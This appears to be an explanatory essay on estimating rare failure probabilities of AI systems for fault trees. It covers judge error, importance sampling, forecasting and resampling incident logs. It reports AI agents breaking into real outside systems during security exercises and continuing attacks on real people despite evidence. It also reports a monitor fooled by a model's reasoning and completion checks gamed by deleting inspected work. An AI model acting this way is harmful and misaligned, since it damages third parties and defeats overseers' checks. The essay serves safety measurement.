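In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured e for automatic checks that decide when an AI agent has finished a task. They deliberately damaged correct work and counted how often the checks still accepted it. They first found 47 checks that a worker could pass by deleting the thing under inspection. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work, which puts e below about 1.8 percent. But the repairs had drawn on the same kinds of damage. When the researchers tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3 percent of the damaged work.

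If every answer is bad, the checker accepts at least one of five attempts up to 8.7 percent of the time when e is 1.8 percent, and 73.5 percent of the time when e is 23.3 percent. These figures assume independent mistakes. If the checker has a fixed blind spot and the model keeps making the same error, the bad answer gets through on the first attempt or not at all. If the model receives the checker's reason for rejecting its last answer, it may adjust the answer until it falls into a blind spot, which would make retries more dangerous than the formula suggests.

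A retry can also do harm when the first attempt succeeded. Suppose the shop's assistant correctly sends a refund and the payment system processes it, but the confirmation gets lost. The assistant sees a timeout and tries again, and the customer receives the money twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated this kind of fault in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. An agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had either to set up a customer account and send one welcome message, or to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the simulation gave a 35 percent chance of a timeout after an action had gone out, along with other faults such as updates that became visible late. An agent that simply retried after errors duplicated an action in 72 percent of the customer runs and 76 percent of the invoice runs. When the software checked whether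 the action had taken effect before allowing a retry, duplicates fell to 20 percent for both tasks. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain reductions this large.

The checking software also attached an idempotency key to each action, a label that stays the same on every attempt so a server that supports such keys can recognise a repeat and carry out the action only once. In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried duplicated actions in about 20 percent of runs. The rate was 28 percent for an agent that checked and then retried if necessary, and 42 percent for one that retried blindly.

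In the refund tree, a retry therefore also adds a new way to reach the top event. The OR gate needs another input for a payment that goes through but is sent again because its confirmation was lost. This duplicate payment could happen even if the assistant's p(x) were zero, because its probability depends on the network and the payment system.

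## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

The formulas for retries and repeated requests depend on p(x), the failure probability of a single prompt. For most prompts to a well-trained model, p(x) is so small that a tester who samples a few hundred answers sees no failures. That result is consistent with a p(x) of zero, one in a million or one in a thousand, but if a system answers the prompt a million times, the expected number of failures is zero, one or a thousand, respectively.

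### What an ordinary sample can show

Suppose the shop releases a new version of its assistant, and a tester sends it the refund-button text 10,000 times without seeing an improper refund. If every answer is a fresh random draw and the failure probability is p, the chance of n answers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

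$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 answers the bound is 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. If a million customers press the button, about 300 improper refunds would still be consistent with a test that found no failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need 3 million answers without a failure.

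The bound applies to one prompt that the tester chose in advance. If 300 prompts all had a p(x) of 0.0003, about 15 of them would produce no failures in 10,000 answers each, and a tester who labeled those 15 safe would be wrong about all of them. If the tester instead sends n different prompts from real traffic once each, 3/n bounds the average failure probability, P.

When a few failures do turn up, the standard tool is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. For f failures in n answers, its lower end is the p at which f or more failures would occur in only 2.5 percent of samples, and its upper end is the p at which f or fewer would:

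$$\sum_{i=f}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{f}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

Any statistics program solves these equations. For 10,000 answers they give:

| Failures in 10,000 answers | 95% interval for p(x), in failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

With no failures, the upper end is 3.7 rather than the 3 of the 3/n rule, because the interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, while the rule puts the whole 5 percent at the upper end. With one failure, the ends of the interval for p(x) differ by a factor of more than 200. With ten, they still differ by a factor of almost four, which is one reason Angell and colleagues warn that their 10,000-answer estimates are unreliable for the rarest harms. The relative standard error after f failures is roughly 1/√f, so getting it down to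 about 30 percent takes ten failures. For a p(x) of one in 100,000, that means about a million answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give the same figure in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

### The floor set by the judge

More answers help only as long as the judge can tell real failures from false ones. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and φ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate of flagged answers is then

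$$p_{\text{flag}} = s\,p(x) + \varphi\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

When p(x) is much smaller than the judge's false-positive rate φ, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, which uses a language model to measure how often users see forbidden content. If the true rate is 0.1 percent and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless items, about half of all detections are false.

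Solving the equation for p(x) gives a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{flag}}-\varphi}{s-\varphi}$$

In principle this removes the false alarms, but for rare failures the tester would have to know φ very precisely. Suppose φ is 1 in 10,000, p(x) is one in a million, and the judge catches every real failure. In a million answers it flags about 101, of which one is real. Chance alone moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10, which hides the real one. More answers would shrink that noise, but an error of only 1 percent in φ would still be as large as p(x) itself. To know φ to within 1 percent, someone would have to check about 100 million harmless answers by hand. In practice, then, a purely automatic count cannot measure p(x) when it is below φ.

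A person who reads the 101 flagged answers can estimate failure probabilities below the floor. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the related recommendation that testers collect several flagged answers per request before counting an attack as successful, because many first flags are false alarms.

Missed failures also raise the upper bound from a sample with no flags. If the judge catches only a share s of the real failures, n answers without a flag give an upper bound of 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 16 percent of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, caught 17 percent of the harmful answers and flagged only about 1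 percent of the harmless ones. With that judge, 10,000 answers without a flag would give an upper bound of 0.0017, nearly six times the value for a perfect judge. These error rates come from answers to jailbreak attempts, and a judge presumably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals, so a tester would have to measure s and φ again on the system under test. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that without human labels, a judge's report of zero failures cannot bound the true rate at all, because s could be close to zero.

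### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is an established statistical technique for estimating rare events. The tester draws answers from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and then corrects for the modification. Write p(y | x) and q(y | x) for the probabilities that the original and the modified model give answer y, with J(x, y) again equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for p(x) by q(y | x) changes nothing:

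$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,J(x,y) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,J(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the modified model, with each failure weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified model. So the tester samples k answers from the modified model, has the judge mark them, computes this ratio for each failure, adds up the ratios and divides by k. If the modified model gives some harmful answer 500 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as 1/500 of a failure.

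Suppose the new version of the shop's assistant can give only three answers to the refund button:

| Answer | Original model | Modified model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the refund | 0.9990 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
| Grants it outright | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Grants it as a special exception | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.00067 |

The true p(x) is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. If ten answers from the modified model contain five refusals, two outright refunds and three exceptions, the estimate is (2 × 0.004 + 3 × 0.00067)/10 = 0.001. With three outright refunds and two exceptions, it would be 0.0013. Ten answers from the original model would contain no failures 99 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers from the modified model, the standard error is about 5 percent of p(x). A tester would need about 430,000 answers from the original model to get the same standard error.

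The method goes wrong when the modified model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the modified model gives the outright refund with probability 0.001 and the exception with probability 0.499. The weights become 0.8 and 0.0004. In nine out of ten batches of 100 answers, no outright refund appears and the estimate is about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the others, one appears and the estimate is about 0.008, eight times the true value. The average over many batches is still correct, but hardly any single batch comes near it. The tester gets no warning, because every batch contains about fifty failures, which looks like enough for a reliable estimate.

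Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five open models that they had also sampled 10,000 times per request. They tuned one modified version of each model on a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 answers per request from it. Most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain a failure that rare only about 5 percent of the time. They also tested the models for flattery with 20 harmless but leading questions and for invented facts with another 20, and the advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for the rarer fault.

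The comparison is least reliable at very low probabilities, where the method would be most useful. At a p(x) of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers contain about one failure, so the failure rate measured from them could be several times too high or too low. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose ordinary samples contained no failures, so the comparison cannot check the estimates for those requests. I would trust the method down to about 1 in 10,000, and treat an estimate such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 as meaning only "very small".

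The tester also needs the model's weights, so only developers can use the method on most commercial systems. The experiments did not include conversations of more than one turn. For these, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user and multiplying the ratios of all the model's turns.

Judge errors carry over into the estimate, sometimes magnified. In the refund example a refusal has a weight of 1.998, so if the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, the estimate rises by about 0.002, twice the true p(x). Importance sampling requires fewer answers, but it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, which may differ from how often the model fails.

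### Alternatives from 2026

Liu and colleagues start many answers from the original model rather than a modified one, and pause them at intervals. At each pause they sort the unfinished answers into groups by how close each seems to a failure, then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many. Each answer has a weight, and they adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. This keeps the final estimate correct on average even when the sorting is poor, although poor sorting makes the estimate noisier.

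They retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and the same judge, averaging over five runs:

| Kind of request | p(x) from 10,000 ordinary answers | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.026 | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 0.038 | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 129% | 26% |

The weighted ensemble did better in all three, but 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27, 39 and 3 failures respectively, so only the last row involves a rare event. A harder test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and estimated the probability of a toxic ending, which was about 1 in 80,000. The best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself. A version that sorted unfinished answers by their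 toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and recomputed the estimates from the answers they already had. The importance sampling estimate was off by 58 percent because the modified model had concentrated on the old kind of failure and rarely produced the new one. Most versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2 percent of the true value. An investigator who learns only after an incident what the harmful answer looked like would also be changing the definition of a failure after the test.

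Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from the physics of molecules. They cut a finished answer at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep the new version with a probability that favours more extreme scores. Repeating this thousands of times produces answers from the far tail of the distribution, and a statistical correction then recovers how often the original model would produce them. They tested the method on an even smaller story model, with 8 million parameters and one fixed opening, and the rare event was a children's story that is very hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, generating 8 million stories let them study some that the model would produce once in a hundred trillion attempts.

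Ordinary sampling cannot confirm a probability that small. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly their own size, so they claim accuracy only to the order of magnitude. The method doesn't require the model's weights, but the tester must be able to make the model continue from a partly written answer. It also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. A readability index does this, but a judge that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" gives the search no intermediate scores to follow, and Dorman and colleagues say that someone would first have to construct a smoother substitute.

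A 2026 post by Pernice and Aranguri, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolates along a straight line instead of weighting samples. They take a less safe variant of the model and sample from a series of blends between the two. Blends close to the variant fail often, so their failure rates can be estimated from few samples. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original, so they extend the line to estimate the original's failure rate. If the rate were 10 percent at a blend of 60 percent original and 1 percent at 80 percent, the line would give 0.1 percent for the original itself. They stress that the straight line is only an observed regularity and may not hold elsewhere.

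The factor of 30 in the title measures how well the method sorts prompts, and is only weak evidence that its probability estimates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the open model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. Requests with a p(x) of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000 belong to the same group, so a method could do well on this test even if its estimates were wrong by a factor of 50. Their method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison they sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

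| Method | Access needed | Ordinary answers used as a check | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | 10,000 per request | 10 to 20 times |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The model's internal states | About 1 million (stories), 10,000 (harmful requests) | About 2 times, on stories |
| Rewriting from a random cut (Dorman and colleagues) | Answers only | 4.2 million | None given as a single figure |
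| Line through blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores of the model and a less safe variant | 100,000 per request | Up to 30 times, for sorting |

To estimate the probability of a leaf in a fault tree, I would use importance sampling with a tuned modified model and check the result against as large an ordinary sample as the budget allows.

### From tested prompts to the prompts that users will send

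All four methods start from a prompt chosen in advance. A deployed system also faces prompts that nobody has tested, and some of those may be far riskier. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways of estimating the probability that a random input makes a small model choose a particular token under greedy decoding. They found importance sampling over the inputs the most accurate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them and returns an estimate of zero.

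In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long answers, without access to its weights. They also use greedy decoding, so only the prompts are random. Their prompts come from a mathematical construction, and they warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

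In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest p(x) among the n prompts that users will send, based on tests of a much smaller number, m. SABER, the method for forecasting repeated jailbreak attempts, extrapolates to more attempts at known requests, whereas this method extrapolates to unseen prompts.

Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds. It roughly predicts the highest p(x) among n prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each p(x) into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, says that for many distributions the share of cases above a high score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts scoring above ψ, then in the tail

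$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

with a negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Since a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor every time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. In an invented example, a test of 1,000 prompts finds that one in 100 has a p(x) above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p(x) above 1 in 10,000:

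| Prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | tested |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | tested |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

No prompt in the test had a failure rate close to 1 in 60, but the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 will exceed that rate.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecast on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, put to two Claude models and their untuned base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler forecast that assumes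 the scores follow a normal distribution. Using the same fit, they also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of up to 500,000 requests gets a single answer. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of messages.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues replaced p(x) with the probability that the model answers with one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed from the token probabilities in a single pass. This proxy ignores every other wording of the same information, so it is lower than p(x) by an unknown amount that may differ from prompt to prompt. They therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 requests and 100 to 500 sampled answers to each, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. Most, but not all, of the upper tails followed the predicted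 line, and the forecasts correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the riskiest request would fail more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with importance-sampling estimates of p(x). If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a p(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

They estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula matched the other 70 percent well. This was a fairly easy test, since the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. The rewordings also seem to have been split at random, in which case nearly every original request had versions in both sets.

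Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails. According to the formula, if the riskiest kind of prompt becomes ten times as common, the worst of 10,000 prompts will be about as likely to cause a failure as the worst of 100,000 was before. In the example, the forecast should then have been 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 460. The shop could see a shift like that every January, when late refund requests pile up. People who want harmful answers also make risky prompts more common, because they adjust their requests to whatever the model will answer.

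A forecast can also be wrong when traffic has not changed. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so another random set of test prompts would give a different line. More seriously, the line describes only the kinds of failure that the test contained. If one message in 50,000 has some odd feature that always makes the assistant fail, a test of 1,000 messages has a 98 percent chance of containing no such message. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary messages, and the line through them gives no information about the odd one.

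## Which number belongs in an incident's fault tree

An incident investigator already has a failure to study, and usually a log with the prompt that led to it, whereas a forecaster uses tested prompts to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. The investigator can resample, which means running the model repeatedly from the logged prompt and counting how often the failure recurs. Resampling supplies only some of the numbers that an incident's fault tree may need, because investigators ask three different questions.

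| Question | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How likely was this outcome in this context? | p(x) for the logged prompt | Resampling the logged prompt, unchanged |
| How often will it recur? | P times the number of exposures | Sampling from the prompts that the system will receive |
| Would a barrier have helped? | The failure rate with the barrier and without it | Resampling the logged prompt both ways |

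For the refund prompt, the first number is 0.132. The second depends on how many late requests the shop expects, and the third depends on the effect of a change such as adding another line to the assistant's instructions.

### Resampling after a real incident

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic used resampling to study four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

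The researchers resampled three of the four incidents. They cut the log of a run at a chosen action, kept everything before the cut and let the same model continue. Another model then graded whether the continuation contained the harmful behaviour. Some continuations lasted a single turn and others several. In the longer ones, a Claude model made up the replies of the software tools. These are the shares that repeated the behaviour when the log was unedited:

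| Model | Where the log was cut | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | As it settled on a harmful plan | Went ahead on the next turn | about 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | During its run | Acted against the outside system | about 69% |
| Internal research model | Where it had stopped its attack | Did not stop within ten actions | 94.5% |

In the logged run in the last row, the research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) listed that decision as one reason for cautious optimism. When later resampled from the same point, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of continuations, so the logged outcome was good but unlikely.

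A model that rarely stops within ten actions may still stop later. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, 57 percent of runs would still be going after 100 actions and 6 percent after 500. But the decisions may be strongly correlated, in which case a run that does not stop early could go on indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth, and longer resamples would help settle it.

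Anthropic reports these results as percentages without the number of resamples, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for them. If the 5.5 percent came from 11 of 200 continuations, for example, the exact 95 percent confidence interval would be about 3 to 10 percent.

The assessment also reports that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs in simulated security exercises, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5. These runs started from scratch and were not resampled from the logged incident. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would give lower rates. The 82 percent figure therefore does not estimate p(x) for the logged incident or the average failure probability in ordinary use.

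### Where to cut the log

The obvious place to split a single question and answer into prompt and output is just before the answer's first token. An agent's log can be split in hundreds of places, because the model reads a longer prompt at every step, and each of those prompts has its own failure probability.

Shen and colleagues' method for measuring an agent's remaining chance of success also works for harm. Let $v_t$ be the probability that a run ends in harm when the model continues from step t. It starts at $v_0 = p(x)$ for the original prompt, changes with each step, and is 1 once the harmful act has happened. For the refund prompt, it goes from 0.132 to 0.9 if the answer opens with "Yes", to 0.5 with "Perhaps" and to 0.01 with "No".

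An investigator looks only at logs that ended in harm, and these contain more than their share of dangerous intermediate states. A run that reaches a state with value $v_t$ ends in harm with probability $v_t$, so the average over harmful logs weights each state by its own value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,v_t \mid \text{harm}\,] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v_t^2]}{v_0} = v_0 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[v_t]}{v_0}$$

For the refund prompt, cutting after the first token raises the average estimate from 0.13 to 0.78. The variance never decreases as the cut moves later, because each further step gives more information about how the run will end. The estimate therefore rises, on average, as the cut nears the harmful act. In a single log, however, the estimate can drop from 0.132 to 0.01 before it climbs to 1, as it does when the assistant opens with "No" and then makes an exception.

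Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 show such a fall. The researchers resampled five-turn continuations from two points. From the earlier point, when the model was still exploring, between 74 and 89 percent of continuations left the bounds of the exercise. From the later one, as the model was settling on its plan, about 45 percent did. In a separate single-turn test from that later point, the model went ahead in 77 percent of samples, presumably because the grader counted different things. The definition of the outcome can therefore affect the estimate as much as the choice of resampling point.

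The contrast is wider in a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Mythos 5 acted against real outsiders in 9 of 43 runs of one challenge, or about a fifth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the most serious of these runs just before one harmful act. They added 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person, and the model still continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 resamples.

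Both rates can be correct, but they belong to different basic events. "The model acts against outsiders when given this challenge" has a probability of about 0.2, while "The model continues, having already prepared the attack" has a probability close to 1. Assigning the second probability to the first event would overstate the risk about fivefold. If the tree uses the later cut, it also needs a leaf for reaching that point. An AND gate then joins the two leaves, and the general rule that Jahanian gives multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first.

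Reading the log is a poor way to find the step that led to a failure. Shen and colleagues had four AI judges mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed coding runs, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Restarting from many points is more reliable but took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. A compromise that takes less computation is to resample from the original prompt and from the last point at which a barrier could have acted, and to report both results.

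### What has to match the incident

A resample estimates p(x) only if the same model version reads the same prompt under the same settings. Anthropic continued the Mythos 5 log with other models, and at the point where Mythos 5 declined to go ahead 23 percent of the time, Opus 5 always declined. But when Opus 5 continued the research model's log, it hardly ever declined. Such tests show how a replacement model might react to another model's half-finished work, and Anthropic warns against reading them as the new model's own tendency.

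The system instructions, the sampling settings and any filters outside the model must match too. This is harder when the log is a summary. During long tasks, software often has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. In the UK AISI run, the summary wrongly described real people as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones before every experiment. Their replays therefore gave the model less misleading information than it had during the incident. This makes its persistence more striking, but it also means that none of the replays measures p(x) for the logged prompt itself.

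Tool results are the hardest part of a run to reproduce. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh environment and comparing every output with the log, after masking harmless differences such as timestamps. They discarded a run at the first mismatch, and 70 of 94 runs passed. Nobody can safely rerun the commands after an incident on the live internet, so Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues each had a model invent the tool results. The model under test may notice that they are invented. In a broader set of simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main replay results for this reason.

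Even a saved copy of the environment can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of the model. Five copies restored from each saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 states at a 5 percent tool failure rate and in 20 states at a 20 percent rate. The saved copies lacked the current position of the random-number generator, and restoring that position too removed every difference.

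Agreement among reruns therefore does not prove that they match the incident. However, the final score was the same in all 24 states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change what a language model does. An investigator estimating p(x) does not need to reproduce the original random draws, but the tools in the reruns must fail as often as they did in the live system.

Finally, the investigator should leave the logged failure out of the count, because it is in the sample only because it failed. If ten resamples produce no further failures, including it would raise the estimated failure probability from zero to about 9 percent.

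### How often it will happen again

The resampled failure rate for an incident's prompt is the wrong number for a forecast, because the prompt was selected for having failed. In System C, whose average failure probability is 1 percent, the prompts behind incidents fail again 10.9 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate by all the system's traffic would predict about eleven times too many failures. A forecast needs either P or a separate rate for each kind of prompt, along with a count of exposures.

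An incident's estimated failure rate depends on which runs count as exposures. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that broke into outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Dividing the seven known runs by that larger total gives about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ mainly because the larger total consists mostly of runs in which this kind of failure could hardly occur, so the lower rate is no guide to the next security exercise with an open connection.

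Four of the first six runs were also attempts at the same task. If the six are counted as independent events, they are consistent with an expected number between 2.2 and 13.1 in another 141,006 runs. If the four are counted as one event, there are only three events, and the range is 0.6 to 8.8. The number that occurs next time depends heavily on whether the set includes another task like that one.

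The rate also depends on the model. UK AISI ran its challenge 122 times across several models, and 10 runs led to unsanctioned action against outsiders. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those in 43 runs, while the other models together had one in 79. Using the pooled rate of 8 percent to forecast Mythos 5's behavior would understate its own rate of 21 percent by more than half.

Simulated scenarios also can't supply P unless they resemble the traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 varied scenarios and ran each several times. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack in 60 percent of runs and Opus 5 in 1 percent. In Anthropic's exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and Opus 5 in 31 percent. The two teams counted different acts in different situations, and both chose situations that would provoke those acts.

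### Testing a barrier

To find out whether a barrier would have helped, the investigator resamples from the same point in the log with and without the barrier. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) applies this design to agents' working notes, and keeps the log fixed because two complete reruns of a task may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test.

Anthropic tested a reminder placed at different distances before a harmful step by Mythos 5. The reminder was that only the systems named in the task were within bounds.

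| Position of the reminder | Resamples that stopped at once |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Immediately before | 90% |

In a fault tree, the leaf "the reminder fails to stop the model" would have a probability of 0.1 if the software repeated the reminder at every step and 0.6 if the model had last seen it three turns earlier, so a single figure for the reminder would obscure the difference.

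The effects of other barriers differed just as much. A notice on the outside system saying it was off limits cut the rate at which Opus 4.7 acted against that system from 69 to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A record showing that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that it was. Järviniemi and colleagues found that an explicit prohibition in Mythos 5's summary reduced continued attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25. The exact interval for the remaining risk is wide, from about 2.5 to 31 percent.

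Inserting any text can change a model's behaviour, so the comparison needs a placebo. When Anthropic's researchers began the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, it stopped in 14 percent of resamples, compared with 5.5 percent without the sentence. An investigator testing a warning should compare the stopping rate it produces with the 14 percent. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also uses a placebo when testing replacement actions. It puts the agent's original action through the same restoring and restarting procedure as the replacement, then runs the same agent forward an equal number of times from each.

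Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if an investigator removes a harmful step from the log but leaves its effects in the environment, the model faces a log and an environment that could not have occurred together. The barrier must either act before the damage or be tested in an environment that matches the edited log.

### Evaluating the tree prompt by prompt

Multiplying the failure probabilities at an AND gate understates the risk if the filter is worse on the prompts that defeat the model, and Anthropic's results suggest that this can happen. One of its monitors reads transcripts after the fact and flags reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers showed it only the actions and their results. The reasoning treated the environment as a simulation, which helped to produce the harmful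 behaviour and also led the monitor to miss it.

The remedy is to compute the top event separately for each kind of prompt, using that kind's own leaf values, and only then to average:

$$\Pr(\text{top}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\; T\bigl(p(x),\, m(x),\, \dots\bigr)$$

Here π(x) is again the operational profile, T is the calculation done by the tree's gates, and m(x) is the share of harmful answers to x that the filter misses. Multiplying probabilities is much safer within one kind of prompt, because the shared cause is fixed. Averaging each leaf first and running the tree once would give the same answer only if the leaves did not vary together. Retries also need to be calculated for each kind of prompt before averaging, because a prompt that failed on the first attempt is more likely than average to fail on the second.

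Jahanian states that an AND gate can never be more likely than its least likely input, which limits the error from assuming independence. If a harmful answer has a 2 percent probability and a filter failure has a 10 percent probability, the probability of both is 0.2 percent if they are independent and at most 2 percent otherwise.

### One tree from start to finish

Suppose a company's assistant gave a harmful answer, and a filter that should have blocked it let it through. The user had pressed "regenerate", so the assistant produced five answers to the same prompt. The top event is that at least one harmful answer reaches the user. Each answer needs an AND gate, because the answer must be harmful and the filter must miss it. An OR gate joins the five AND gates.

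The investigator resamples the logged prompt 100 times and finds two harmful answers. A person has read every answer, so false alarms are not a concern. Earlier tests found that the filter misses 10 percent of harmful answers. With independent leaves,

$$1-(1-0.02\times 0.1)^5 \approx 0.010$$

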